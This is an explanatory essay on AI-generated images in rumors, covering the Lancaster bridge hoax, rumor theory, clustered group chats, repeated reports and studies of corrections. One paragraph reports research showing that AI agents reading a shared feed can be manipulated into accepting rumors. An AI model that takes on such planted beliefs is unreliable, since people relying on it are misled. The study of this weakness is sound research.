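# Synthetic images in online rumors, and whether correction works

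## What are synthetic images, rumors and corrections?

A synthetic image is a picture that looks like a photograph but was generated or substantially altered with AI. A rumor is an unverified claim that people pass on because it seems important or useful to them, and it may turn out true or false. Synthetic images now often accompany rumors as apparent proof, including in closed groups, such as WhatsApp chats or private Facebook groups, where only members see the posts and they often know one another. A correction is a message telling people that a specific claim or image is false. Researchers want to know how much synthetic images change what people believe and share, and how much of a false belief remains after a correction.

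In one well-documented example, a fake picture of a damaged railway bridge disrupted trains in the north of England in December 2025. Late on December 3, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, and some residents feared an accident at the nearby nuclear power station, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Did the earth move for you* (2025). A picture then spread on social media of a brick bridge in Lancaster with its wall partly collapsed and rubble on the ground. Network Rail, the public company that runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains over the city's Carlisle Bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, but the bridge was intact. The closure delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025)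 reports that the line was open again by 2 a.m., less than three hours after the earthquake.

Sources disagree about how the picture was made. PetaPixel describes an AI-edited photo and blames a prankster. Two weeks after the earthquake, a law firm's commentary, CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), still treated AI as a suspicion and the picture's origin as unverified. Lord Hendy, a transport minister, called it AI-generated without qualification in a written answer to Parliament on December 22, which Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025) reproduces. He also explained that the trains stopped because Network Rail treated the picture like an unconfirmed call from a member of the public. Its protocol for such reports is to halt traffic and send inspectors while other staff check CCTV and drivers' reports. A false rumor can therefore do harm even among people who doubt it. Nobody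 at Network Rail had to believe the picture, because a train on a broken viaduct would be so much worse than a ninety-minute delay that even a modest chance of damage justifies stopping traffic.

### Rumor, news, gossip and disinformation

DiFonzo and Bordia (2007) give the fullest definition of rumor in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*. They define a rumor as an unverified statement that seems useful to the people who repeat it. It must also circulate, so a suspicion that someone keeps private doesn't count. Rumors arise in ambiguous or threatening situations, as in Lancashire that night, and people use them to work out what is happening and to manage the risk. In RIT's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them*, DiFonzo describes rumor more simply as an attempt to "figure out the truth with other people."

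A rumor is unverified, but it can be true. After the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, people there traded explanations for what had happened. One was that the Allies had sprayed a fine gasoline mist over the city. Another, which was correct, was that the bomb drew its energy from splitting small particles. On DiFonzo and Bordia's account, both were rumors because the people repeating them had no secure grounds for either.

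The same test separates rumor from news, which someone has confirmed or should have. A claim can be a rumor even when news organizations report it. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they reported anarchy, rape and killings in New Orleans on the word of the mayor and the police chief, and the reports later proved unsubstantiated. The distinction depends on how well the evidence stands up. People may be confident in a claim because they want it to be true, it fits what they already think, their friends believe it, it matches their own experience, or they trust its source. Only some of these reasons hold up when challenged. Most people would consider a photograph one of the stronger kinds of evidence, so a convincing fake makes a rumor look verified while the real evidence remains as weak as before.

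Gossip is evaluative talk about individuals, usually about their private lives. People use it to bond, exclude rivals and teach one another a group's norms, and it may rest on good evidence. Gossip and rumor can overlap, as in DiFonzo and Bordia's example of talk about President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, which was gossip because it concerned his private life but also rumor because of its political stakes. They distinguish both from urban legends, which are stories with a plot and a moral that turn up in many towns with the local details changed.

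Disinformation belongs to a different scheme, which sorts messages by truth and motive. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* defines misinformation as false information shared without meaning harm, disinformation as false information knowingly shared to cause harm, and malinformation as genuine information shared to cause harm. The same picture can therefore be disinformation when a forger posts it out of malice and misinformation when a worried neighbor forwards it. In both cases, it is a rumor for anyone who receives it without good grounds to believe it.

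The Lancaster picture fits the scheme badly. If its maker was a prankster, he or she knew it was false but may have intended no harm. *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025) defines disinformation more broadly, as any false information that people deliberately create and spread, which would include a prank. Because the maker is unknown, it remains unclear how to classify the picture. This is a good reason to study rumors by their evidence, which outsiders can examine, and to leave motive aside unless somebody has established it.

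### Three kinds of misleading picture

Not all misleading pictures are synthetic. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) sorted more than 150,000 pairs of posts and user-written notes from X, largely automatically, into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated material. When they checked a sample of the pictures by hand, they agreed with the automatic label in 91 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the category, so the distinctions are workable.

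A miscaptioned image is a real photograph with a false claim about what it shows or where or when it was taken. In February 2025, Facebook posts claimed to show a woman found stabbed by a canal in Bradford, in northern England. According to *Facebook hoax posts share old photos with claims women found ‘stabbed’* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, the photograph showed a woman after a car accident in South Australia in 2017. A near-identical post about a town at the other end of the country used a photograph from Los Angeles. Miscaptioned images take no skill to make and remain the most common of the three kinds.

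An edited image is a real photograph whose content someone has changed. The American fact-checkers at PolitiFact traced one such picture, of a truck that had struck a bridge in Mamaroneck, New York. The crash was real, but someone had added the slogan on the trailer, "all aboard the Trump train."

A synthetic image can show an event that never happened. In June 2026 Facebook users shared a picture of migrants climbing out of a truck on the M62 motorway in northern England. Full Fact's *No evidence viral picture of ‘migrant lorry’ stopping on M62 is real* (2026) reported an invisible watermark in the file, which pointed to OpenAI's image tools, and the highways agency knew of no such incident. The line between synthetic and edited images is unclear because people can also use AI to alter real photographs, as PetaPixel thinks someone did in Lancaster. Definitions usually count a photograph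 substantially altered with AI as synthetic, as the one above does.

Checkers need different methods for the three kinds of picture. With a miscaptioned or edited picture, they can look for the original, and finding it usually settles the question. A wholly synthetic picture has no original, so they have to show that the event did not happen. This is harder, and Full Fact said only that there was "no evidence" the M62 picture was real. Sometimes checkers can look at the place itself, though few rumors concern a spot with a camera. *Shaky claims about 'collapsed' Qld bridge spread after quake* (Wise, 2025) reports that an AI image of a collapsed Queensland bridge spread on social media after an Australian earthquake in August 2025, and that a flood webcam showed the bridge still standing.

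Any of these pictures may be probative, meaning it would be evidence for the claim if it were real, or it may only illustrate the subject. The Lancaster picture was probative, while a stock photograph of a train beside the words "bridge down in Lancaster" would have been an illustration.

### What studies measure

Weikmann and colleagues measured belief that the image is real separately from belief in the claim. For the image, they asked participants how accurate, authentic and believable they found it. For the claim, they asked whether the event had happened, for instance whether the Frisian Islands, off the Dutch coast, were under water because of rising seas. The two beliefs can differ, since someone could correctly judge the Bradford photograph to be real and still be wrong about the stabbing. If the Lancashire earthquake had cracked the bridge, the claim would have been true even if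 the picture was fake.

People base other judgments on a rumor's claim, such as whether a man is guilty, whether a route is safe, or whom to blame. A member of a neighborhood group might accept that a picture of a local teenager breaking into a car is fake and still trust him a little less. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which false information continues to shape people's reasoning after they learn it is false. A study that measures only whether people think the picture is real will miss this effect.

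Willingness to share a rumor is also distinct from belief in it. People often pass on a rumor while warning that they are not sure it is true, but they still help spread it. Most experiments can only ask whether people would share a post, which is a weaker measure than counting what they actually share.

A warning can reduce belief in false claims without helping people tell them apart from true ones. Suppose people rate true claims at 5 out of 7 and false ones at 3, and a warning lowers the ratings to 4 and 2. The gap between the ratings, which researchers call discernment, is still 2 points, so the warning has only made people more suspicious of everything.

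### The interventions

Platforms, fact-checkers and ordinary users have several ways to respond to a misleading picture:

- Platforms attach an AI label to show that someone made or altered an image with AI, sometimes on the strength of its provenance (its recorded origin and editing history); the label leaves open whether the accompanying claim is true.
- A harm label is a notice that a post is misleading, manipulated or false.
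- Professional fact-checkers investigate a claim and publish a verdict, which a platform may display with the post.
- Users write and rate crowd notes, and X displays one under a post only after raters from different political camps agree on it.
- In a closed group, a friend or relative can reply that the picture is fake.
- Teachers, researchers or platforms can train people in advance to examine pictures and their sources.
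- People can put the picture or the claim to an AI chatbot and talk it through.

Experiments sometimes blend these categories. Weikmann and colleagues compared an AI label, a fact-check and a crowd note, but they gave all three the same message, that the photo was AI-generated and the claim was misleading, and changed only the named source. Their "AI label" was therefore also a harm label, so their results cannot show how people react to the words "Made with AI" alone.

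### How to read an experiment

If a platform puts notes under some posts and the people who see the notes believe the posts less, the notes may have worked, or those people may have been warier to begin with. A randomized experiment addresses the second possibility by randomly assigning people to see the same post with or without a note. The people who see no note are the control group. With enough participants, the groups will have about the same mix of wary and trusting people, so any difference in their answers comes from the note or from chance.

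Weikmann and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,018 people in the Netherlands. Each person saw one simulated social media post containing an AI-generated picture, then rated their agreement with its false claim on a scale from 1 to 7. About half saw a post on immigration, such as one showing refugees pitching tents in a public park. Among them, the control group averaged 3.31 and the group shown a crowd note averaged 2.56, a gap of 0.75 points.

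Whether 0.75 is a lot depends on how much people's answers vary anyway. The usual measure of that is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the group's average. It was 2.17 in the control group and 1.92 in the note group, or about 2.05 for the two together. Dividing the gap by the spread gives

0.75 / 2.05 ≈ 0.37

which is the standardized effect, written as *d* or in "SD." Because the points on the scale cancel out, researchers can compare a study that used a seven-point scale with one that used a hundred-point slider. By convention about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In more tangible terms, take one person at random from each group: with an effect of 0.37, the one who saw no note will be the stronger believer about 60 times in 100, where 50 would mean that the note did nothing. (That conversion assumes bell-shaped answers, and these bunched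 toward the bottom of the scale, so it is approximate.)

Chance may still have affected this result. Each immigration group had only about 130 people, and with numbers that small the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. Across both topics, immigration and climate change, the control group averaged 3.07 and the crowd-note group 2.69, a smaller effect of about 0.19. The statistical test on all four groups gave a *p*-value of .14. This means that if no label had any effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in seven, and researchers normally want fewer than one in twenty. Weikmann and colleagues conclude that the labels were ineffective overall. That seems too strong, because all three labeled groups averaged below the control group and an experiment of this size can easily miss a small effect.

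Random assignment makes the comparison within an experiment fair, but it doesn't make the experiment resemble a family chat. These participants saw a single post from someone they didn't know, the survey kept it on their screens for at least 12 seconds, and they rated it within minutes. In a closed group, the same picture might come from a cousin, arrive three times in an evening with other people's alarmed comments, and be corrected the next morning or never. The experiment could therefore overstate or understate how well correction works. Enforced attention probably makes labels look more effective than they are, since a person scrolling quickly may not notice them, while a correction from a trusted friend could work better than one read in a survey.

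## Why do rumors take hold in close-knit online groups?

People pass on rumors mostly when something that matters to them is unclear and nobody they trust has explained it. Rumors take hold more easily in close-knit groups because members hear the same story from several people they know and often can't tell that it came from one source. Psychologists and sociologists developed the first part of this explanation between the 1940s and the 1960s, and later tests have supported some of their ideas better than others.

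### Importance times ambiguity

The American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman studied the rumors that spread through the United States after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. People claimed that the whole fleet was gone and that Washington dared not admit the losses. In a 1945 article, which Schramm (1960) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, Allport and Postman proposed that rumors about a subject circulate in proportion to its importance and its ambiguity. Their 1947 book turned this into a formula:

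R ~ i × a

In the formula R ~ i × a, R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is how much the subject matters to people, and a is how ambiguous the evidence is. If either i or a is zero, there should be no rumor. A family in Cornwall with no plans to travel had little reason to discuss Carlisle Bridge on the night of the Lancashire earthquake, and neither did an inspector standing on it. The formula predicts that the talk came from people who use the line and can't see the bridge.

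Ambiguity can come from conflicting reports or distrust of the official one, as well as from official silence. On February 20, 1942, Allport and Postman asked about 200 college students whether the losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the government had reported, and 68 percent said they were. Three days later, President Roosevelt devoted a radio speech to denying the rumors. Among similar students questioned on February 25, about 44 percent of those who knew of the speech still believed the rumors, compared with about two-thirds of those who had missed it. Students weren't randomly assigned to hear the speech, so part of that gap may reflect who chose to listen.

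Nobody has shown that importance and ambiguity multiply. Tamotsu Shibutani made this point in his encyclopedia article *Rumor*, though he agreed that Allport and Postman had picked the right variables. A strict test would have to measure both on scales with a true zero, which psychologists don't have.

There is better evidence that each ingredient matters. Shibutani describes a study by Leon Festinger and colleagues in a housing project, where a rumor spread that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. Of the residents with children aged one to five, 62 percent had heard it, compared with 28 percent of the others. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, hinted to a few pupils at a girls' school that someone had stolen examination papers. In some classes, the principal later took a girl out without explanation.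 According to Bordia and DiFonzo (2013), in *Rumors during organizational change*, the planted rumor traveled at nearly twice the rate among pupils who saw this happen. Bordia and DiFonzo attribute the difference to uncertainty, whereas Schachter and Burdick, in their own summary, attribute it to the importance of the issue. Removing a classmate without explanation probably raised both, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

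A more serious objection is that people often create the ambiguity themselves. Donovan (2007), in *How Idle is Idle Talk?*, reviews a century of rumor research and criticizes the assumption that rumor simply fills a gap in the news. One of her examples is a telephone service that checked rumors in Detroit during the racial conflict of the late 1960s. There were plenty of real clashes to ask about, but most callers reported general fears not tied to a particular incident. The same thing can happen in a neighborhood group. A member who asks "does anyone know who those men in the van are?" makes an ordinary van seem mysterious, and members who already fear burglars will suggest explanations.

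### What retelling does to a story

Allport and Postman are best known for experiments that resemble the game of telephone. Someone described a picture projected on a screen, giving about twenty details, to a volunteer who couldn't see it. That volunteer repeated the description to another, and so on through six or seven people, while an audience compared each version with the picture. More than forty groups took part, including students, hospitalized soldiers, schoolchildren and police officers.

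In Allport and Postman's experiments, about 70 percent of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, most of them early on. They called this leveling. The remaining details became more prominent, which they called sharpening. In one chain, every teller kept the unusual word "remonstrating." Tellers also changed the story to fit what they expected, which is assimilation. They moved a drugstore from the middle of a block to the corner, where drugstores usually are, and said a Red Cross truck loaded with explosives was carrying medical supplies. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with that picture, the final teller put the razor in the Black man's hand. Allport and Postman couldn't tell whether this came from hostility or just a familiar stereotype, since people with no particular prejudice might make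 the same mistake.

Field studies don't support the conclusion, drawn from laboratory experiments, that a rumor is never a valid guide to belief or conduct. Schachter and Burdick found no distortion in the rumor they planted at a school. Other rumors grow as they travel. Shibutani describes one about the murder of a 15-year-old girl, in which suspicion fell on a man who had hired her as a babysitter, and people kept adding stories about his marriage and his absence from a party on the night of the crime. *Mass Communication and The Study of Rumor* distinguishes complex messages, which shrink when experimenters pass them through artificial groups, from spontaneous rumors in real communities, which tend to grow.

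Allport and Postman listed five ways their laboratory differed from life, and they thought four of them made the laboratory versions unusually accurate. The exception was that volunteers could not question the person who told them the story. Judging by the school experiment, this may matter more than they supposed, because a listener who can ask "who had the razor?" can correct many errors.

When people forward a picture through an online group, the picture stays much the same, but information such as where it came from, when it was taken and how sure the sender was gets lost. *Heard it through the grapevine* (Amble, 2011) reports a Kellogg School of Management study which found that rumors come to be treated as facts because tellers fail to pass on how certain they are. "My brother-in-law thinks this might be the bridge" can become "the bridge is down" in two steps, with the same picture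 attached to both.

### Rumor as collective problem-solving

Shibutani studied rumors among Japanese Americans whom the government held in internment camps during World War II, and he saw people there trying to work out what was going to happen to them. He thought the game of telephone was the wrong model for rumors. In his account, rumor appears whenever people want more news than trusted channels supply. They then pool what they know, guess at the rest, and settle on the version that seems most plausible to them.

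A group can reason in this way and still be badly wrong. Shibutani's example is the German army that invaded Belgium in 1914. The soldiers had expected no resistance, and the Belgian army's guerrilla tactics shocked them. They interpreted events through what they knew of French irregular fighters in the war of 1870, and concluded that priests were urging civilians to commit murder and that church towers held machine guns.

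According to Shibutani, how carefully a group reasons depends on its mood. When excitement is mild, people talk through their usual contacts, examine reports critically and reach a reasonably accurate account. In a catastrophe, they talk to anyone and accept whatever fits the prevailing fear or anger. When bored, they pass on stories they don't believe, for entertainment. The same closed group might do all three in a month. Once most members accept a story, the rest come under pressure to conform, and seeing others act on a rumor makes it more credible.

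Online rumor discussions look much as Shibutani would have expected. When Bordia and DiFonzo analyzed them, they found people asking for information, supplying it, interpreting it and declaring belief or disbelief. DiFonzo told TIME in a Q&A that online discussions tend to follow the same path as face-to-face ones and end in either consensus or a split.

The theory explains less when people don't want a shared answer. In 1969 a rumor spread that Paul McCartney had died in a car crash three years earlier and that the Beatles had secretly replaced him. Donovan reports that a researcher who followed the rumor found believers and skeptics far apart and barely talking to each other. In her own research on internet newsgroups that discussed crime rumors, the two sides did engage, but when skeptics pointed out holes in a story, believers used the criticism to produce a version that was harder to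 refute.

### Anxiety, uncertainty and trust

From the 1970s, the psychologist Ralph Rosnow, and later DiFonzo and Bordia, shifted attention to the feelings of people who pass rumors on. The main factors they added were anxiety, trust in official sources and belief in the rumor itself.

DiFonzo and Bordia followed one division of a manufacturing company as it cut its workforce in half. They surveyed employees four times, twice before the company announced the layoffs, and asked how many rumors they had heard in the past month and how many they had passed on. In all four surveys, the more anxious and uncertain employees repeated a larger share of the rumors they heard. Employees who trusted management spread rumors when they were anxious or uncertain, but those who distrusted it spread them regardless of how they felt. If this also applies to neighborhood groups, reassuring news from the police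 or the council will reduce rumor-spreading among members who trust those institutions but do little for the rest.

Allport and Postman believed that telling a rumor relieves tension, but the layoff study found no sign of relief. Employees who heard more rumors at the first survey were more anxious and uncertain at the second. The rumors may not have caused the anxiety, since the company was going to lay off half of the employees, and those who heard the most rumors may have been in the departments most at risk.

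Experiments on anxiety are small. Walker and Beckerle (1987), in *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, told 24 students that they would have to retake an examination orally. While they waited, half watched a classmate fail and the others went over easy sample questions. Those who saw the failure repeated rumors more eagerly. Pezzo and Beckstead, in *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*, studied rumors about a student's sudden death from meningitis and about the sniper attacks around Washington, DC. They note that earlier research fairly consistently links transmission to anxiety about the rumor itself, and less consistently to a generally tense situation or to belief in the rumor. So a parent worried by a particular story is more likely to forward it than a parent who is just generally tense.

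Whether people pass on a rumor also depends on their relationship with the listener. People usually avoid delivering bad news. In an experiment that Bordia and DiFonzo describe, business students were readier to pass on a rumor that their school would rise in the rankings than one that it would fall. But other researchers found that people would share bad news with a friend, though not a casual acquaintance, if the friend might find it useful. This probably helps explain why groups of friends and neighbors attract so many warnings about break-ins, dangerous products and strangers near the school. Forwarding a warning seems considerate and takes little effort, and people who don't forward it may feel responsible if the threat turns out to be real.

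Close ties can also discourage people from spreading rumors. Someone who regularly brings false stories to the same group will lose credibility, and Bordia and DiFonzo argue that people in lasting relationships therefore avoid spreading rumors they don't believe. This doesn't stop them from sharing false rumors they think are true.

### What dense ties change

In a clustered network, a person's contacts also know one another. Families and military units are clustered, and a WhatsApp group is an extreme case because every member sees every other member's posts.

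In *Rumor clustering, consensus, and polarization*, DiFonzo, Bourgeois and colleagues (2013) built small laboratory networks to test how the pattern of links between people affects rumors. They ran 27 networks of 16 people in a first study and 33 in a second. Participants discussed ambiguous situations by computer, such as the unexplained death of a professor. Each then picked one of four rumors to explain the situation, for example that an angry student was the killer. Some networks, which the researchers called "family" networks, consisted of connected clusters. In others, the links formed a regular grid, a street-like ribbon or a random pattern.

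In the more cliquish networks, neighbors settled on the same rumor, which split the network into pockets with different explanations. The researchers also found some evidence that groups moved toward consensus, that rumors persisted, and that people's beliefs became more extreme, especially where neighbors agreed. The participants had no way to investigate the professor's death, so a pocket that agreed on the angry student had no better information than the others, only different conversations. Neighbors who all disagreed with a person also strongly influenced which rumor that person thought made the most sense. A member of a family chat who hears the same objection from everyone is in this position, and so is a lone skeptic when everyone else believes the story.

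Close-knit groups seem to harden attitudes toward outsiders only when their members are like-minded. *Network Structure Moderates Intergroup Differentiation Of Stereotyped Rumors* (DiFonzo, Suls and colleagues, 2014) pooled three experiments with 26 groups of 16 people. Each group mixed two kinds of people, such as women and men, deaf and hearing people, or eight Democrats and eight Republicans in the months before the 2008 presidential election. They discussed nine rumors based on stereotypes. People who talked mostly with their own side came to believe more strongly in rumors that flattered it or disparaged the other, but only if the network was also clustered into cliques. On this evidence, a political rumor is more likely to take hold in a party activists' chat than in a school parents' chat with members from both parties. The parents may still be like-minded about something else, such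 as newcomers to the town.

*Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* (2025) reports a more recent experiment, on opinions instead of rumors. It put 456 students at a university in northeastern China into online networks and asked them about social issues, such as whether people buy Huawei products for their quality. As its title indicates, clustering helped people with a minority view hold together and influence others. If rumors behave the same way, a story that most of a town rejects could survive for a long time in one Facebook group.

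A rumor could also spread outward from a close-knit group. *Echo chambers and viral misinformation* simulates stories that people adopt only after enough of their contacts have. In one setting, a story had about a 65 percent chance of reaching most of a randomly connected network, and more than an 85 percent chance when the network contained one tight cluster with the most favorable degree of isolation. Members of a cluster share contacts, so several of a person's contacts soon adopt the story, which can then spread from the cluster to the rest of the network. The simulated members did not have to be more gullible than other people. How well the result applies to a real story depends on whether people wait for several contacts to adopt it first, which is plausible for an odd claim about a neighbor and less so for an urgent warning.

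In *Political rumoring on Twitter during the 2012 US presidential election*, Shin and colleagues (2016) examined 330,538 tweets carrying political rumors. They found that false rumors circulated among like-minded followers and that users seldom corrected them.

### Five friends and one post

Bordia and DiFonzo also cite evidence that people believe a rumor more strongly the more often they have heard it. This is sensible when the reports are independent. If five people separately report a fire on the high street, there is probably a fire, but their reports are weaker evidence if they have all read the same post.

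Suppose you think a story has a 5 percent chance of being true. Suppose also that any one friend is twice as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. A 5 percent chance means odds of 1 to 19, and each independent report doubles the first number. After five reports the odds are

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, against 19

and 32 / (32 + 19) ≈ 63 percent. You should now think the story more likely true than false.

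If instead the friends all repeat a single post, you have only one report, because the other four messages would have arrived whether or not it was true. The odds are then 2 to 19, and your belief should reach only about 10 percent. Most real cases lie between these two. With two original witnesses and three people repeating them, the odds are 4 to 19, or about 17 percent. Repetition can add a little evidence if friends think before they forward. In the single-post case, if each of the four repeaters was 1.1 times as likely to forward a true story as a false one, your belief should rise from 10 percent to about 13 percent.

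Economists call the mistake of treating such reports as independent *correlation neglect*, or persuasion bias. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) attributes it to limited attention, because working out who learned what from whom takes a long chain of inferences. The review describes an extreme version, by Eyster and Rabin, in which each person assumes that everyone who spoke earlier was relying only on private information. With the numbers above, a single weak clue can then produce near certainty. Say that Meg sees the post and the four others have no evidence of their own, but each announces how likely the story now seems:

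| Who speaks | What they count | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meg | the post | 2 to 19 | 10% |
| Tom | Meg | 2 to 19 | 10% |
| Asha | Meg and Tom | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Joe | Meg, Tom and Asha | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| Lin | all four | 256 to 19 | 93% |

Lin has counted Meg's clue eight times, once directly and seven times through the others. Few people are this naive, and nobody in a family chat states odds. But it is easy to recognize the pattern in which each message is a little more confident than the one before and none adds new facts.

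Language models can also accept rumors that circulate in a group. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested AI agents that drew on a shared feed. Their rate of accepting rumors stayed above 50 percent both when they took a majority vote and when a separate judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. The paper compares this with studies in which repeated statements from one source gave people an impression of wider agreement.

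Group chats make it hard to see when several people are repeating a story from the same source. WhatsApp labels forwarded messages but doesn't show who first wrote them, and the label is lost when a friend retells the story in their own words. Members can learn a lot by asking each person where they heard it. If five people all saw it in the same other group, their five reports count as one.

### When groups sort true from false

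Rumors in some groups are accurate. According to Shibutani, the sociologist Theodore Caplow studied informal communication among American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War and found that many reports became more accurate as they spread. The soldiers had a strong interest in the truth and tried to check what they heard. When officials denied a detail, it dropped out of the story. The rumors traveled along a few established paths, and men who proved unreliable lost their place in them.

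Workplaces offer similar evidence. RIT puts the accuracy of most workplace rumors at 95 percent, based on surveys of employees and interviews with public relations professionals. That figure is probably too high, because people remember rumors that came true better than those that didn't. It is still believable that most workplace rumors are accurate, since employees badly want to know about their jobs, some of their colleagues have seen the plans, and an official announcement eventually settles the matter. Bordia and DiFonzo argue that accuracy depends on whether people want the facts and can get them, and that rumors spread to please friends or defend one's own group are less likely to be accurate.

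By this standard, a closed group can be good at judging some rumors and bad at judging others. The fake picture of the Lancaster bridge would have been easy for a local group, because one member could have walked to the river and checked. The picture of migrants climbing out of a truck on the M62 would have been much harder. Nobody in a typical group could check it, no announcement was bound to follow, and people who dislike immigration had a reason to want it to be true. Online groups may also be less able than the soldiers to exclude unreliable sources, since few families will remove a relative from the chat for sharing a false rumor.

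### How far this applies to WhatsApp and neighborhood groups

Most of this evidence comes from barracks, offices and laboratories. In the clustering experiments, participants chose among rumors that the researchers supplied, about situations that did not affect them. Relatives who have argued for thirty years may influence one another more than those participants did, or may have learned to ignore certain family members.

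Large studies of online rumors seldom cover private groups, because they rely on posts that researchers can collect. USC ISI's *What if we could see disinformation coming?* describes a team that gathered 5.7 million posts, including forwarded messages, by nearly a million users of X, TikTok, Truth Social and Telegram during the 2024 American election campaign. The team linked users across platforms through the stories they took part in, and its forecasts, made up to two weeks ahead, were more than 94 percent accurate. So rumors moving between these platforms are fairly predictable. But the data include no WhatsApp chats or private Facebook groups, and a rumor can circulate there early on, as the 2024 story about immigrants eating pets in Springfield, Ohio, did. WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so researchers can study a family chat only if its members hand over their conversations, and the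 families who agree may not be typical.

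## What does a realistic picture add to a rumor?

When a rumor arrives as text, members of a group have to decide how far to trust the person who sent it. A realistic picture seems to let them see the event for themselves. Even a picture that provides no evidence for a rumor can make people more likely to believe it.

### Pictures as records of events

People trust recordings partly because a camera records whatever is in front of it, whereas a witness can lie or misremember. Faking a recording also used to take time and money, which Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) gives as a reason for relying on video and audio more than on sketches, spoken statements or even photographs. Photographs have long been easier to fake than video, but people trust them too. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, cite earlier research in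 which people trusted photographs even when they distrusted the source, such as the National Enquirer, an American tabloid.

Trusting pictures is fairly safe as long as fakes look wrong, but many no longer do. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, showing things like dented cars, spoiled food and storm damage. A language model described each photograph, and six image generators recreated it from the description. In a test, 136 members of the public correctly distinguished real pictures from synthetic ones 64.8 percent of the time. On images from the two strongest generators, they scored 48.5 and 51.0 percent, about what they would get by guessing.

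These pictures resemble the ones in neighborhood rumors more closely than the faces and politicians in many other studies do. The team left out polished, staged photographs and chose pictures with poor framing, motion blur and uneven light, so an amateurish look did not mean a picture was real. Participants also knew that some pictures were fake and were looking for them. People reading a family chat usually aren't looking for fakes, so they would probably do worse at telling them from real pictures.

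Realism matters most when the picture is probative, meaning that it seems to offer evidence for the claim. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025) links realistic, probative images to greater belief in false headlines. Newman and Schwarz point out in *Misinformed by images* that miscaptioned images can mislead in the same way.

### Pictures that prove nothing

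Newman and colleagues tested whether a picture makes a claim seem truer even when it is irrelevant to the claim. They showed 92 students in New Zealand 80 celebrity names, half of them with a photograph of the person at work. Some students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" and the others judged "This famous person is dead." They had three seconds for each name. One photograph showed John Key, then the country's prime minister, at a podium. Such a photograph might suggest that the person is alive, but it gives no reason to think the person is dead.

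The photographs made students more likely to answer "true" to both claims. The effect was clearest for names they didn't know well, and it appeared again among 48 students in Canada. In another experiment, 70 students judged general knowledge claims, such as that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. A photograph of macadamia nuts doesn't help settle that question, but pictures like it still made students more likely to answer "true," mainly on the harder claims.

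The effect doesn't depend on people finding photographs credible in themselves, because short verbal descriptions raised "true" answers about as much as photographs did. Newman and colleagues tested this with another 54 students, giving some of them descriptions in place of the photographs, with details such as the person's hair, sex and occupation. They suggest that any related detail helps people imagine the claim being true, and that people who are unsure mistake what they imagine for evidence. The experiments can't show whether people interpret the details selectively, use them to call up further thoughts, or find the claim easier to think about.

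The effect is more reliable in some settings than in others. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) reports that it lasts. But Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015), in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, concluded that it varies with the circumstances in which people judge the claims. In the 2012 experiments, every student saw some claims with pictures and some without, much as in a social media feed. In an online group where almost every post has a picture, the pictured claims might not have the same advantage.

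Smelter and Calvillo (2020), in *Pictures and repeated exposure increase perceived accuracy of news headlines*, ran four experiments with 659 people in total and found that headlines also seemed more accurate when shown with a picture. The effect was about the same for true and false headlines, so the pictures did not help people tell them apart.

This suggests how an illustration can make a rumor more believable in a neighborhood group. Suppose a member writes that men in a white van are photographing houses, and adds a stock picture of a white van. The picture isn't evidence for the claim, but members who know nothing else about it may find the story easier to imagine and therefore more plausible. Those who know that the van belongs to a surveying company should be less affected, since the laboratory effect was weak when people already had some knowledge.

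### Seeing the same picture again

People in a group may see the same picture several times in an evening as different members forward it. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, tested whether repetition alone makes a picture more credible. They showed people real photographs and AI-generated images, then mixed these with new ones and asked whether each image depicted a real person, place or event. People judged the repeated images more credible than the new ones, whether the images were real or AI-generated.

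Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media* also reports that the effect was stronger among skeptical participants, who generally rated images as less credible. The university's explanation is that cautious people may rely more on repetition as a sign of truth. Another possible explanation is that people who start with low ratings have more room to raise them.

In the earlier example of five friends repeating one post, the extra messages added almost no evidence, but each still came from a person who might have known something. Here the repetition involved no new people, and it still increased belief. In a real group, the two effects could add up when a member sees the picture for the third time and notices that a third relative has sent it. Grinfeld and colleagues measured only whether people thought the image was real, not whether they believed the accompanying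 story, though Smelter and Calvillo did find that repeated headlines seemed more accurate.

### Pictures that change what witnesses remember

A picture can also affect people who saw the real event. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) gave 200 Americans two minutes to look through 24 photographs, including holiday snaps, news pictures and a wedding. The participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes and saw a second set. One group of 50 saw the same photographs again, and the other three saw AI-edited versions, five-second AI videos made from the originals, or AI videos made from the edited versions. Only 12 of the 24 photographs had edited versions, which, for instance, added a military vehicle or changed a bride's expression.

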